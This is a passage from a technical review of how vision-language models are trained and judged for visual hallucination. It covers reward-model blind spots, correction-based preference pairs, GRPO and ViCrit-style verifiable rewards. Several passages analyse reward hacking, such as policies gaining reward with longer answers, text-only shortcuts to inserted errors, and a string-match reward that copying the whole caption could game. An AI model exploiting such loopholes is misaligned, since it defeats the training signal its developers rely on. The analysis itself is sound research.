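Detection was higher than the edit score for every judge on both larger datasets. Across all 36 combinations of judge and dataset, it was higher in 32, equal in three and lower in one. In six combinations, detection was above 50% even though the edit score was below 0.2, which an auditor might take as proof that the judge ignores the image. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on the map questions, where it detected every inserted error but had an edit score of zero. That result is based on 22 examples. Some of the other five may be less reliable, because the detection rates have no confidence intervals and a rate slightly above 50% could be due to chance.

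Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether the edits were too small to see by changing the height of a bar in a chart by different amounts. If so, larger changes should have produced more changed verdicts, but for three of four judges they didn't, and for the fourth the effect was tiny. The judges may have detected the edit but given more weight to the wording of the response. Their argument about the confound depends only on the reading staying the same, so it holds whether or not the judges detected the edit.

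### What remains of the charge

Because of the confound, a low edit score doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image, but most of the judges were still poor at catching visual errors. On the second measurement, which the confound doesn't affect, seven of the nine averaged between 0.48 and 0.65. They often failed to score a correct response above one with a false visual claim, even though they were shown the original image. The two that did well were a recent Google model and VisualPRM-8B, a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a response rather than the whole.

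The researchers held back a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, to check their prediction, and it detected only 21% of the errors in charts. Zhang and colleagues used this model as the base for their reward model. Ties probably explain much of the low figure, since a judge that scores at random and never ties would get about 50%. But a tie is also a failure in training, because the policy gets no extra reward for correcting an error if both versions score the same.

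The edit scores still show a real weakness, even if it isn't blindness. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge registered only about 54% as many values after an edit as before it. An edited chart is as legitimate a picture as the original, so a judge should be able to read both.

Park and colleagues used the second kind of test, which alters the response and leaves the picture unchanged, so the confound is no reason to discount their error rates. Khanbayov and Kurban themselves consider this kind of test better, because judges usually work with unedited images.

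Neither measurement reliably predicted how judges behave when choosing among several responses, as in best-of-*n* sampling. On charts, all eight judges tested sometimes chose a response with a visual error, from 11% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision. VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time despite its high detection rate. Eight judges are too few to be conclusive, and Li and colleagues found a strong correlation, above 0.9, between six judges' scores on VL-RewardBench and how much they improved answers to exam-style questions through best-of-8 sampling. But some of those questions come from the same source as the benchmark's reasoning pairs, and choosing the right exam answer is a different task from catching a wrong colour.

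### Errors that strong models make by themselves

Both controlled tests use errors that researchers inserted, which may be easier to detect than errors a model makes on its own. Saito and colleagues used natural errors for HalDec-Bench. Annotators checked about 104,000 sentences from image descriptions and marked 16,800 as wrong. Detector models then received the image with one sentence at a time and scored that sentence from 0 to 100.

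The results are in AUROC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. Each column gives results for descriptions written by one model, and the average covers eight such models.

| Detector | ShareGPT's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
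| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |

Strong detectors are useful on descriptions from weaker models but do much worse on those from strong models. No detector scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's sentences. Strong models make fewer errors, in about 6.5% of sentences compared with more than a quarter for ShareGPT, but the remaining errors are subtle. The training signal therefore weakens as the policy improves, unless the detector improves too.

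The same detectors do much better on artificial errors. GPT-5-mini scored 94.6 on FOIL, an older test that inserts errors by rule, but 69.7 on errors that GPT-4o made naturally. FOIL's sentences are also shorter and simpler, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, the error rates that Park and colleagues measured on altered responses may well understate the error rates on mistakes that a strong policy makes.

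Wrong counts and wrong facing directions were among the hardest errors to detect. Detectors also tended to give higher scores to sentences from the start of a description, correct or not, even though they received each sentence alone. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences are often generic overviews of a kind common in training data. In the long description of the bicycles, the wrong number is in the first sentence.

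Models also score their own errors leniently. GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own false sentences than to Llama-4's. Gemini-3-Pro scored 54.2 on its own descriptions, but this may not reflect leniency, because every detector struggled with them. Leniency matters because developers often build a reward model from the same model as the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Training on preference pairs might reduce it, but HalDec-Bench measures it only in general models.

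A mediocre detector can still be useful if it only has to pick the sentences it scores highest. The 109-billion-parameter version of Llama-4 had an AUROC of 67.8 on GPT-4o's sentences, but only 5% of the sentences in its top-scoring fifth were wrong. Selecting sentences this way works well for cleaning a dataset, but reinforcement learning is harder because the policy adapts to the detector's scores.

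Finding the wrong words is even harder than finding the wrong sentence. In another test, Saito and colleagues told four models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it. The best model, the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama-4, located only about 24% of the segments that people had marked.

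## Training on corrections instead of overall preferences

A single label on a whole description doesn't record which words led to it. Since 2023, several groups have kept preference pairs but constructed them to show where the error is. At first people found the errors, and later models did. If this method makes small errors much rarer, the problem is more the coarseness of the usual labels than the use of preferences.

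### Captions for the reward model

The earliest of these projects kept one label per pair and changed the question labellers answered. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000 to train a model called LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers chose the response with fewer hallucinations, rather than the one they preferred overall, and compared helpfulness only when the two tied.

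Ordinary RLHF on these labels still didn't make the model more accurate. Its score stayed at 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about photographs for which GPT-4 checks each answer against a person's, while its score for general conversation rose from 86.3 to 93.4. According to Sun and colleagues, the reward model was too weak to detect some hallucinations, and the policy earned more reward by writing longer answers.

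To fix this, they showed the reward model five existing captions of the photograph, both during training and when it scored responses. The labels stayed the same. If a caption mentions three bicycles, the reward model can catch the mistake in "four" by comparing two pieces of text, without counting anything in the picture. The MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1. However, the researchers also added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with known answers, so the gain can't be attributed to the captions alone. Captions also help only with details that somebody wrote down, and few people would mention which side of the bicycles the dog was on.

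### Rewriting only the wrong words

RLHF-V, published later the same year, changed the preference pairs themselves. Yu and colleagues gave annotators descriptions and answers from Muffin, an open vision-language model, and asked them to rewrite only the segments that the image contradicted. Each pair used the corrected version as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. In the long description of the bicycles, an annotator would replace "Four" with "Three" and leave the text about the dog, the sign and the quiet street unchanged.

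The researchers used about 1,400 of these pairs, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments in 64 words. About a sixth of the corrections, or roughly 600, were to numbers. In the earlier hypothetical, where one generic pair in 200 differed only in a count, 1,400 generic pairs would have included seven that did. A correction pair may contain several changes, but they all improve the same response, so the rejected response never has the better count.

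The training loss is DPO with one change. In place of the plain sum of log-probabilities for a response, it uses a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;+\;\gamma\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{changed}}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of changed ones, and the researchers set $\gamma=5$. If each of the fifty words in the long description were one token, the count's share of the weight would rise from 2% to about 9%.

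Even without the weighting, the pairs focus much of the training on the corrected words. Words before the first correction are the same in both responses, so their terms cancel in ordinary DPO. Later words that match follow slightly different text, so their terms nearly cancel. The loss therefore depends mostly on the difference between "Three" and "Four".

### What the corrections contributed

RLHF-V's main result is a 34.8% fall in hallucination, but this figure covers only object errors. People marked the errors in each model's responses to the same 146 requests, and the table shows the percentage of responses with at least one error of each type.

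| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, no further training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Visual questions with known answers | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| The same, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| The same, then corrections with the weighted loss | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Half of the overall improvement came before the model had trained on any corrections. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about pictures with short answers from people. This did not reduce invented objects, but it accounts for most of the fall in wrong numbers. The corrections then reduced object errors by about a third. So for counts, which are harder for preference training, imitating known answers seems to have helped more than the corrections.

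The weighted loss made little difference. The gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is three of the 146 responses, and the weighted version did worse on numbers by four.

Leaving the training images uncropped mattered about as much. Developers often crop images at random to add variety, but a crop can remove one of three bicycles from a picture while the accompanying text still describes all three. When the researchers put cropping back, the share of responses with an error rose from 55.5% to 59.6%.

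In the most relevant test, the researchers replaced their corrections with 2,200 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. They found that 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate about as much as ten times as many rankings. This is good evidence that locating the error makes each label more informative. The comparison is flawed, though, because the corrections were to Muffin's own responses, while the ranked responses came from a different model, which may have tended to make different mistakes.

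Yu and colleagues also expected corrections to remove the shallow wording patterns that lead to reward hacking. But the earlier tests without images, which used a larger release of the same data, showed that some of these patterns remained.

### Models in place of annotators

Both projects date from 2023, and the models they improved were weak by current standards. Later work kept the idea of locating errors but replaced the annotators, because careful correction is slow and expensive.

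Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, had a model check one claim at a time. The policy wrote several responses to the same request, which kept their style similar. A language model split each response into factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question such as "Are there four bicycles?" An open vision-language model answered the questions. Each claim it rejected lowered the response's score by one, and any two responses with different scores could form a preference pair. The researchers dropped some pairs so that the higher- and lower-scoring responses differed in length by less than one word on average. They then trained with DPO, generating new responses and pairs in each round.

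They also tried the labelling model without the splitting step. It agreed with people on 66.7% of pairs when it judged whole responses, and on 96.7% when it judged claim by claim. Claim-by-claim judgements were also better for training. On Object HalBench, a test for objects that are described but aren't in the photograph, 54.5% of the original policy's descriptions contained an invented object. Training on whole-response judgements lowered this to 53.1%, and training on claim-by-claim judgements lowered it to 20.6%.

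Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of coarse feedback. In both cases the policy learned from preference pairs judged by the same model, so the main difference was whether that model had to judge a whole description at once. The result covers only invented objects, and how well the method works for counts depends on how well the labelling model counts.

The labelling model doesn't have to be better than the policy. When Yu and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model check its own claims to label its training data, the share of its descriptions with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. The share of its responses in which people found an error of any type fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. The model could evidently answer questions correctly about details that it got wrong when describing the picture.

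Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, automated the rewriting instead. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to mark errors sentence by sentence, trained an open model to do the same, and had another model rewrite each response using the marks. They put the cost of 16,000 pairs at $600, compared with $4,800 for human annotators. Marking the errors was essential. When the rewriting model worked without the marks, 42.1% of the trained policy's descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 5.3% for the full method.

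Each error also gets a severity score: 1 for a minor detail, 2 for a noticeable mistake and 3 for one that changes how a reader understands the scene. The average over all sentences, $S$, then multiplies the losing response's term in the DPO loss:

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-S\,\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

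In a description of three sentences, one major error gives $S=1$, which is the same as ordinary DPO. One minor error gives $S=1/3$, so training starts by lowering the probability of the wrong text only a third as strongly. Xiao and colleagues intended this, and say that a wrong colour, for example, should matter less than an invented object. This is sensible if training can fix only a limited number of errors, but it weakens the signal for the small errors that overall preferences already capture poorly. The weighting improved the result only slightly, from 6.7% with ordinary DPO to 5.3%.

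### Fewer errors, fewer details

These gains came with a drop in coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that a description mentions. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.3% after training with the severity-weighted loss. Training on coarse feedback from GPT-4V raised coverage to 53.6%, but 17.0% of descriptions on Object HalBench still contained an invented object. RLHF-V shows a milder version of the same pattern, with Muffin's score for detailed descriptions falling from 79.7 to 75.3.

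*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) examined both sides of this trade-off by training LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways on 8,386 pairs that Xiao's group released. In the most elaborate version, two commercial models checked every pair, and LLaVA rewrote the winning response in pairs that both models rejected. The loss also required the winning response to lead by a larger margin when the losing response had more severe errors. The table below shows results on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of the objects present that it confirms, and F1 combines the two. All figures are percentages.

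| Training | Descriptions with an invented object | POPE precision | POPE recall | POPE F1 | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 89.92 | 79.13 | 84.18 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.7 | 90.63 | 78.07 | 83.88 | 49.9 |
| DPO weighted by severity | 38.0 | 90.70 | 78.07 | 83.91 | 50.0 |
| Checked pairs, larger lead for severe errors | 36.0 | 90.25 | 78.33 | 83.87 | 49.6 |

Descriptions contained far fewer invented objects, but the untrained model still had the best F1 on the yes-or-no questions and the highest coverage. Another version, which gave the checking models two worked examples, did worse on descriptions (40.3%) and slightly better on coverage (50.4%).

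Alqahtani and colleagues trained each version only once, on one base model, so the 0.3-point differences in F1 and the order of the trained versions could easily be noise. The similarity between the versions isn't surprising, because with the settings used, the highest severity score shifts the quantity inside $\sigma$ by only 0.05, which makes a pair's initial influence about 2.5% stronger.

### A reward for each part of the description

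The tradeoff may come from how training assigns credit. If one invented object lowers the reward for a whole description, training also makes the true statements in that description less likely. A policy can avoid the penalty by mentioning less.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, scored each part of a description separately. They first made a list of 160 kinds of object and had a model record, for each of 5,000 photographs, whether every one of them was present. They then refined the instructions for each kind of object until people found no mistakes in a random sample of 30 photographs. (Nearly half of the objects appear in fewer than 2% of the photographs, so if the sampling was purely random, many of these checks won't have included a photograph with the object in it.)

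During training, a program splits each response into short pieces, about six per response, and looks up the objects that each piece mentions:

- **Any absent object:** −1, whatever else the piece gets right.
- **At least one present object not mentioned before:** +1.
- **Only objects already mentioned:** 0.
- **No object on the list:** −0.1, to discourage empty phrases.

Each score affects only the tokens in its own piece. No one compares responses, so the scores are verifiable rewards, not preferences.

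The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Measured against their own object list, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. Some of the rise in coverage probably reflects training and testing on the same 160 objects. On AMBER, which has its own labels, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of invented objects barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%.

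This avoids the loss of coverage, but the descriptions don't contain fewer invented objects. For every 100 objects present in the photographs, the original model mentioned 50.5 and invented 6.8, while the trained model mentioned 69.6 and invented 7.2. The error rate fell because the trained model mentioned more real objects. The training therefore helps a lot with getting fuller descriptions, but does very little for someone who needs a description with no invented objects.

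Long and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO and two variants of it, using the same object list but one score for the whole response. All three resulting models did worse than the untrained model on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage. On AMBER, the untrained model scored 76.5, the models trained with a single score between 61.1 and 69.9, and the model trained with the piece-by-piece reward 82.8. When asked for detailed descriptions, the model gave about 42 separate facts per response before training, 32 after GRPO and 24 after one of the variants.

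A reward based on known answers can also be too coarse. One that gave a single score to each description had the same problem of assigning credit, which weakens the case that preferences themselves are to blame.

The finer reward still doesn't depend on the number of bicycles in the bicycle example. Assuming bicycles are on the list, "Four red bicycles lean against a whitewashed wall" earns the full point, just as "Three" would, because the photograph contains bicycles. Positions, colours and the text on the sign don't affect the reward either.

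### Better perception or more caution?

The results in *Beyond Seeing* fit increased caution better than improved recognition of what is in a picture. Improved recognition should lead to more correct yes-or-no answers without loss of coverage, while caution alone should make the model agree less often that an object is present and mention fewer objects. If "yes" is the right answer to half of the POPE questions, which matches the published accuracy, the model's share of "yes" answers fell from 44% to about 43%. Alqahtani and colleagues consider caution a plausible explanation but not an established one.

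The caution was at least selective. A rough calculation from the AMBER figures for ordinary DPO suggests that for every 100 objects present, the model dropped about 1.8 true mentions and 1.6 invented ones. Only about one mention in thirteen was invented before this training, so dropping mentions at random would have removed about twelve true ones for each invented one. Training must have used some signal, in the picture or in the wording, about which claims were likely to be false.

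The model may already have had that signal. The 12-billion-parameter model corrected itself without a better source of information about the pictures, and many of the judges in the previous section could report a detail that they failed to penalise. Long and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed, so their gains must come from how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output. Training of this kind could make descriptions more accurate without improving the encoding of the image.

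Results for yes-or-no accuracy are mixed. In *RLAIF-V*, whose training requests included short questions about images as well as descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AMBER rose from 73.5% to 76.8%. In *Beyond Saying Less*, ordinary DPO slightly improved descriptions but reduced yes-or-no accuracy from 83.9% to 71.8%. Writing a description before answering raised the untrained model's accuracy to 86.9%, and training with the piece-by-piece reward added only another half point, for 87.4%.

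A model can avoid wrong counts by writing "several bicycles" instead of a number, and its coverage doesn't fall because it still mentions the bicycles. The drop in wrong numbers in RLHF-V could therefore come from better counts, fewer stated numbers or both. Yes-or-no questions are a better test because a model can't answer them by leaving the number out. In Xiao and colleagues' AMBER results, their method improved F1 more for the number and existence of objects than for relations and actions. This suggests that corrections can improve answers about counts as well as remove numbers from descriptions, although F1 can also rise when a model says "yes" more often.

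## Training on visual tasks whose answers can be checked

The question "How many bicycles are there?" requires a model to give a number that it could leave out of a description. Once a person has counted the bicycles, a short program can check the model's answer, and training can use the result as the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), doesn't need preference comparisons or a reward model.

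Interest in the method grew after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason largely from mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Researchers soon tried the same approach on images.

### Learning from a group of answers

Most of this work uses GRPO, the algorithm that Park and colleagues used to train their judge. PPO, the older algorithm in the InstructGPT pipeline, usually needs a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward in place of the critic's prediction. The rewards can come from either a rule or a learned reward model.

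Suppose the prompt is the photograph with the question about the bicycles. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy gives five answers: three, four, four, three and two.
2. The rule scores them 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.
3. The average is 0.4, so subtracting it leaves 0.6 for each right answer and −0.4 for each wrong one.
4. Dividing by the standard deviation of the five rewards, 0.49, gives 1.22 and −0.82. These numbers are the *advantages*.
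5. Training raises the probability of every token in the two right responses and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, in proportion to their advantages.

For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then adjusts the policy to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group:

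$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;c_{i,t}\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$ of response $i$, divided by the probability the policy gave that token when it generated the response, and $c_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Clipping limits how much one group of responses can change the policy. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a right answer by more than 20% brings no further gain. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

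The size of an advantage depends on how hard the question is for the policy. If one answer in five is right, that answer gets an advantage of 2. If four are right, each gets 0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, so a policy that always answers "four" when the correct number is three can't learn the right answer from this reward.

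*Artemis* (2025), which applies GRPO to visual perception, recommends rule-based rewards for tasks with explicit rules for judging an answer, such as drawing a box around a named object. There are no such rules for judging a long description.

### Why a description is hard to mark

A correct description of the bicycles could say "three bicycles", "a trio of bikes" or "a red bicycle with two more behind it", or it could leave the number out. A program that compared it word for word with a person's description would reject almost every correct answer. Checking it against a list of facts about the image, such as Long and colleagues' list of 160 kinds of object, works better but only covers what is on the list.

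*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to find an error in an image description instead of writing a description itself. The policy looks at the image, reads a description in which a single detail is wrong, and names the wrong words. If the original description began "Three red bicycles lean against a whitewashed wall" and the altered one begins with "Four", the correct answer is "Four red bicycles". A program can check the answer by comparing strings. Wang and colleagues released the work in June 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the same year.

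The descriptions come from PixMo-Cap, a public set of detailed captions written by human annotators, with an average length of 196 words. After dropping images that were no longer online, the researchers had about 384,000 captioned images. GPT-4 then made 875,000 altered captions, a little over two per original. The researchers told it to replace a noun phrase of two to five words with something visually similar but clearly different. They also asked it to favour small background objects and text in the image, avoid synonyms, and keep the result plausible. In one example from the prompt, a caption for a video game mentions the on-screen name "Instructor Eastwood", and the altered version changes it to "Instructor Westwood".

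Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this task perfectly only if it perceives the whole scene, because any detail might be the wrong one. Guessing doesn't help much. If a caption has 40 noun phrases, a random choice is right one time in 40, compared with half the time for a preference pair.

The reward is

$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the policy names the altered words and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if it writes its reasoning and its final answer in the required places. A right answer in the right format earns 1, and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1. The published formula for the advantage subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group like the one above, with every response in the right format, the two right answers would get 0.54 and the three wrong ones −0.36.

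The string match doesn't penalize the policy for copying extra words before or after the altered phrase, as long as it copies them exactly. Wang and colleagues mention no limit on these extra words, so, as described, a policy could earn the full reward by copying the whole caption. The trained models also improved on a benchmark that requires the exact phrase, so they don't seem to have done this, at least not when tested.

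### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues trained two open models, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They also trained the same models to imitate about 900,000 PixMo-Cap captions, roughly the same amount of data. The table gives percentages for the larger model.

| Measure | Before training | Imitating captions | ViCrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 26.4 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
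| Mentioned objects that are invented | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with diagrams) | 35.2 | 34.8 | 40.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind (simple shapes and lines) | 61.3 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 45.5 | 44.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of eight general benchmarks | 59.8 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

ViCrit training raised scores on general benchmarks much more than imitation did. Drawings and diagrams make up only about 7% of the training images, and documents and charts about 10%, so the model can't have improved just by memorising familiar objects. But some of the gain in mathematics may come from practice at reasoning, which doesn't need images.

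For errors in descriptions, the verifiable reward had no clear advantage over imitation. The first row covers 500 descriptions, so the difference between 21.6% and 21.0% is three descriptions. Imitation did slightly better on the second row. The 7-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with 25.5% after imitation and 25.2% after ViCrit. Someone who only wanted fewer invented objects could have used the same captions for ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the earlier RLHF-V result, where imitating known answers accounted for most of the fall in wrong numbers.

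The researchers also built ViCrit-Bench, a set of 607 images whose captions each have one altered detail. People made these alterations, after checking the captions and correcting their mistakes. In mid-2025 no model reached 50%. OpenAI's o3 led with 47.7%, followed by o1 with 45.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 45.2%, while GPT-4o managed 23.3%. Training raised the smaller Qwen model from 21.9% to 35.6% but the larger one only from 42.4% to 43.0%, about four items. Those averages hide large changes in both directions:

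| Altered detail | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 30.0 | 47.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Colour | 23.8 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 |
| Count | 12.5 | 38.8 | 26.3 | 40.0 |
| Position | 9.9 | 6.2 | 28.4 | 17.3 |
| Text in the image | 45.6 | 21.5 | 54.4 | 25.3 |

The counting results are the most encouraging. There are about 80 items of each kind, and the smaller model went from 10 correct counts to 31.

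The falls for position and text are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute them to an imbalance in the training data. That is plausible for position, because GPT-4 had to change noun phrases and a position often depends on a preposition, but less so for text, which GPT-4 was told to favour.

Strict marking could be part of the reason. The benchmark gives no credit for answers with extra words, although training did. In the example from the prompt, the altered phrase is the word "text" followed by the instructor's name. If a benchmark item counts only the name, a model that learned to give the longer phrase gets no credit, even though it found the error. Strict marking may also lower the scores of o3 and the other untrained models, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that they missed half of the errors.

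### Whether the policy needs the image

A language model wrote the alterations used for training. Inserted errors caused a problem in POVID, where reward models could identify the losing responses, which contained inserted details, almost perfectly without the images.

FOIL, the older test with errors inserted by rule, had a design similar to ViCrit's. *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017) introduced it, with one word swapped in each altered caption, such as "cat" for "dog". In the paper's own test, a model without the images classified 55.6% of captions correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and the paper called language bias minimal. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) tried a simple classifier that represented each caption only as a set of words. It classified 89.3% of captions correctly without the images and 88.4% with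 standard image features added. The swapped word influenced the classifier most in 97% of captions. They found this problem only for nouns, not for verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

A weak test without images can miss a strong shortcut. ViCrit's published results include no test without images, so they don't show how often a model could name the altered words after reading only the caption.

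The text alone probably contains some clues to what was changed. Long captions repeat details, so if one mentions "three bicycles" at the start and "all three saddles" near the end, changing the first number creates a contradiction in the text. Judging by the published prompt, GPT-4 also worked from the caption alone, so it couldn't check whether a replacement suited the scene. Across 875,000 examples, a policy has many chances to learn what GPT-4's replacements tend to look like.

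*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from ViCrit's), a newer benchmark, suggests how much such clues can matter. Gemini-3-Flash inserted errors into corrected captions of about 200 words, and GPT-5.2 looked for them without the image. The researchers removed the errors it found and told Gemini-3-Flash how GPT-5.2 had spotted them, so that it could write better ones. Before this filtering, GPT-5.2 with the image found 75% of the wrong words. After two rounds, it found 53%. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no part in the filtering, fell from 71% to 47%, and a third round made almost no difference. The filtered-out errors were evidently much easier, and a model could find them from the text alone. ViCrit's training data had no comparable filter.

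However, people made the alterations in ViCrit-Bench, so a policy that had only learned GPT-4's habits shouldn't have improved much there. The large gains on counts and colours suggest that it learned something more general. Contradictions within a caption would still help it on both sets. Running the trained models on ViCrit-Bench with a blank image would be a simple way to test how much they rely on those contradictions.

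### Errors in the answer key

Wang and colleagues call ViCrit's reward noise-free. The reward rule is deterministic, but the answers it checks against may be wrong because some PixMo-Cap captions contain mistakes. The researchers corrected captions for the benchmark, first with o3 and then by hand, but they don't describe doing the same for the training data.

Suppose an annotator wrote "a black dog" by mistake, and GPT-4 then changed "three red bicycles" to "four red bicycles". A policy that names "a black dog" has found a real error, but the rule gives it zero for the answer. If other responses in the group named the bicycles, training makes the policy less likely to report the dog next time.

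Such cases push the policy in a consistent direction, because the reward always goes to the error that GPT-4 inserted and never to the one a person made by accident. A policy that detects both errors gets more reward if it can distinguish which one GPT-4 wrote, and the picture doesn't help with that. A few such cases would only slow training down, but the effect depends on how many source captions contain errors, and Wang and colleagues don't give a figure.

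### Inserted errors are easier to find

ViCrit-Bench scores for 2026 models are hard to find, but *DetailVerifyBench* tests a similar skill and has two versions. One has errors inserted into the captions, and the other has errors that Gemini-3-Pro made when it wrote them. Annotators marked Gemini-3-Pro's errors by correcting them. Models had to copy out each caption and mark every wrong word. The F1 scores below combine the share of marked words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that the model marked. A perfect score is 1.

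| Model | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

For wrong numbers alone, Gemini-3.1-Pro found 59% of the words in inserted errors and 17% of those in real ones. The gap is large for nearly every model tested, which agrees with Saito and colleagues' comparison of rule-made and natural errors. Newer models may do better.

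The comparison isn't quite even. More than a third of the captions in the real version contain no error, so a model can lose points there by marking correct words as errors. The real errors are also ones that a strong model made when describing the picture, so many of them are likely to be hard for any model to catch.

The researchers also found that models rank in nearly the same order on both versions (a correlation of 0.86 for F1). This makes inserted errors a reasonable way to compare models, but it is weaker support for training on them. A policy could get much better at finding inserted errors without getting any better at finding the real ones that users encounter.

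### Rewards from geometry

Researchers can avoid altered captions by asking the model where objects are in the image. An annotator marks each object's position, and a formula measures how close the model's answer is. For boxes, the usual measure is *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a dog's true box is 100 pixels square and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels out of 12,000, and the score is about 0.67.

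Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the ones behind RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, used rewards of this kind for four tasks in *Perception-R1*. For finding a described object, the reward is the overlap between the model's box and the true box. For reading a page, it depends on how many single-character edits separate the model's text from the true text. For counting, the model marks a point on each object and then counts the points, and the reward depends on how far the points are from the true positions. For detecting every object in a picture, the reward combines rewards for the number of objects, their positions and their types with a penalty for missed objects.

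If there are several objects, the program has to decide which prediction belongs to which object. It tries to match them so that the total reward is as high as possible, which means that the model can list the bicycles in any order. The answer reward is then the average over the model's predictions:

$$S_{\text{answer}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\big(y_i,z_{\hat\sigma(i)}\big)$$

where $y_i$ is one of the model's $N$ predictions, $z_{\hat\sigma(i)}$ is the object matched to it, and $\Phi$ measures how well they agree. If the model marks three bicycles perfectly and adds a fourth that isn't there, and the extra point earns nothing, the average is 0.75. But if it marks only two of the three, both perfectly, the formula as published gives full marks. The counting results suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in practice.

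Such rewards are useful because they give partial credit. If the policy gets the final number wrong in all eight of its responses, a rule that checks only the number gives every response zero, and there is nothing to learn. With points, some responses will usually be closer than others and earn a higher reward.

Yu and colleagues trained separate models for each task on 5,000 to 10,000 examples. They started from Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters, or from Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion for object detection. They also fine-tuned the models to imitate correct answers:

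| Task | Before training | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, validation images | 60.2 | 58.0 | 78.1 |
| Counting, test images | 50.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO+) | 77.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| Reading a page of text | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Detecting all objects | 16.1 | 25.9 | 31.9 |

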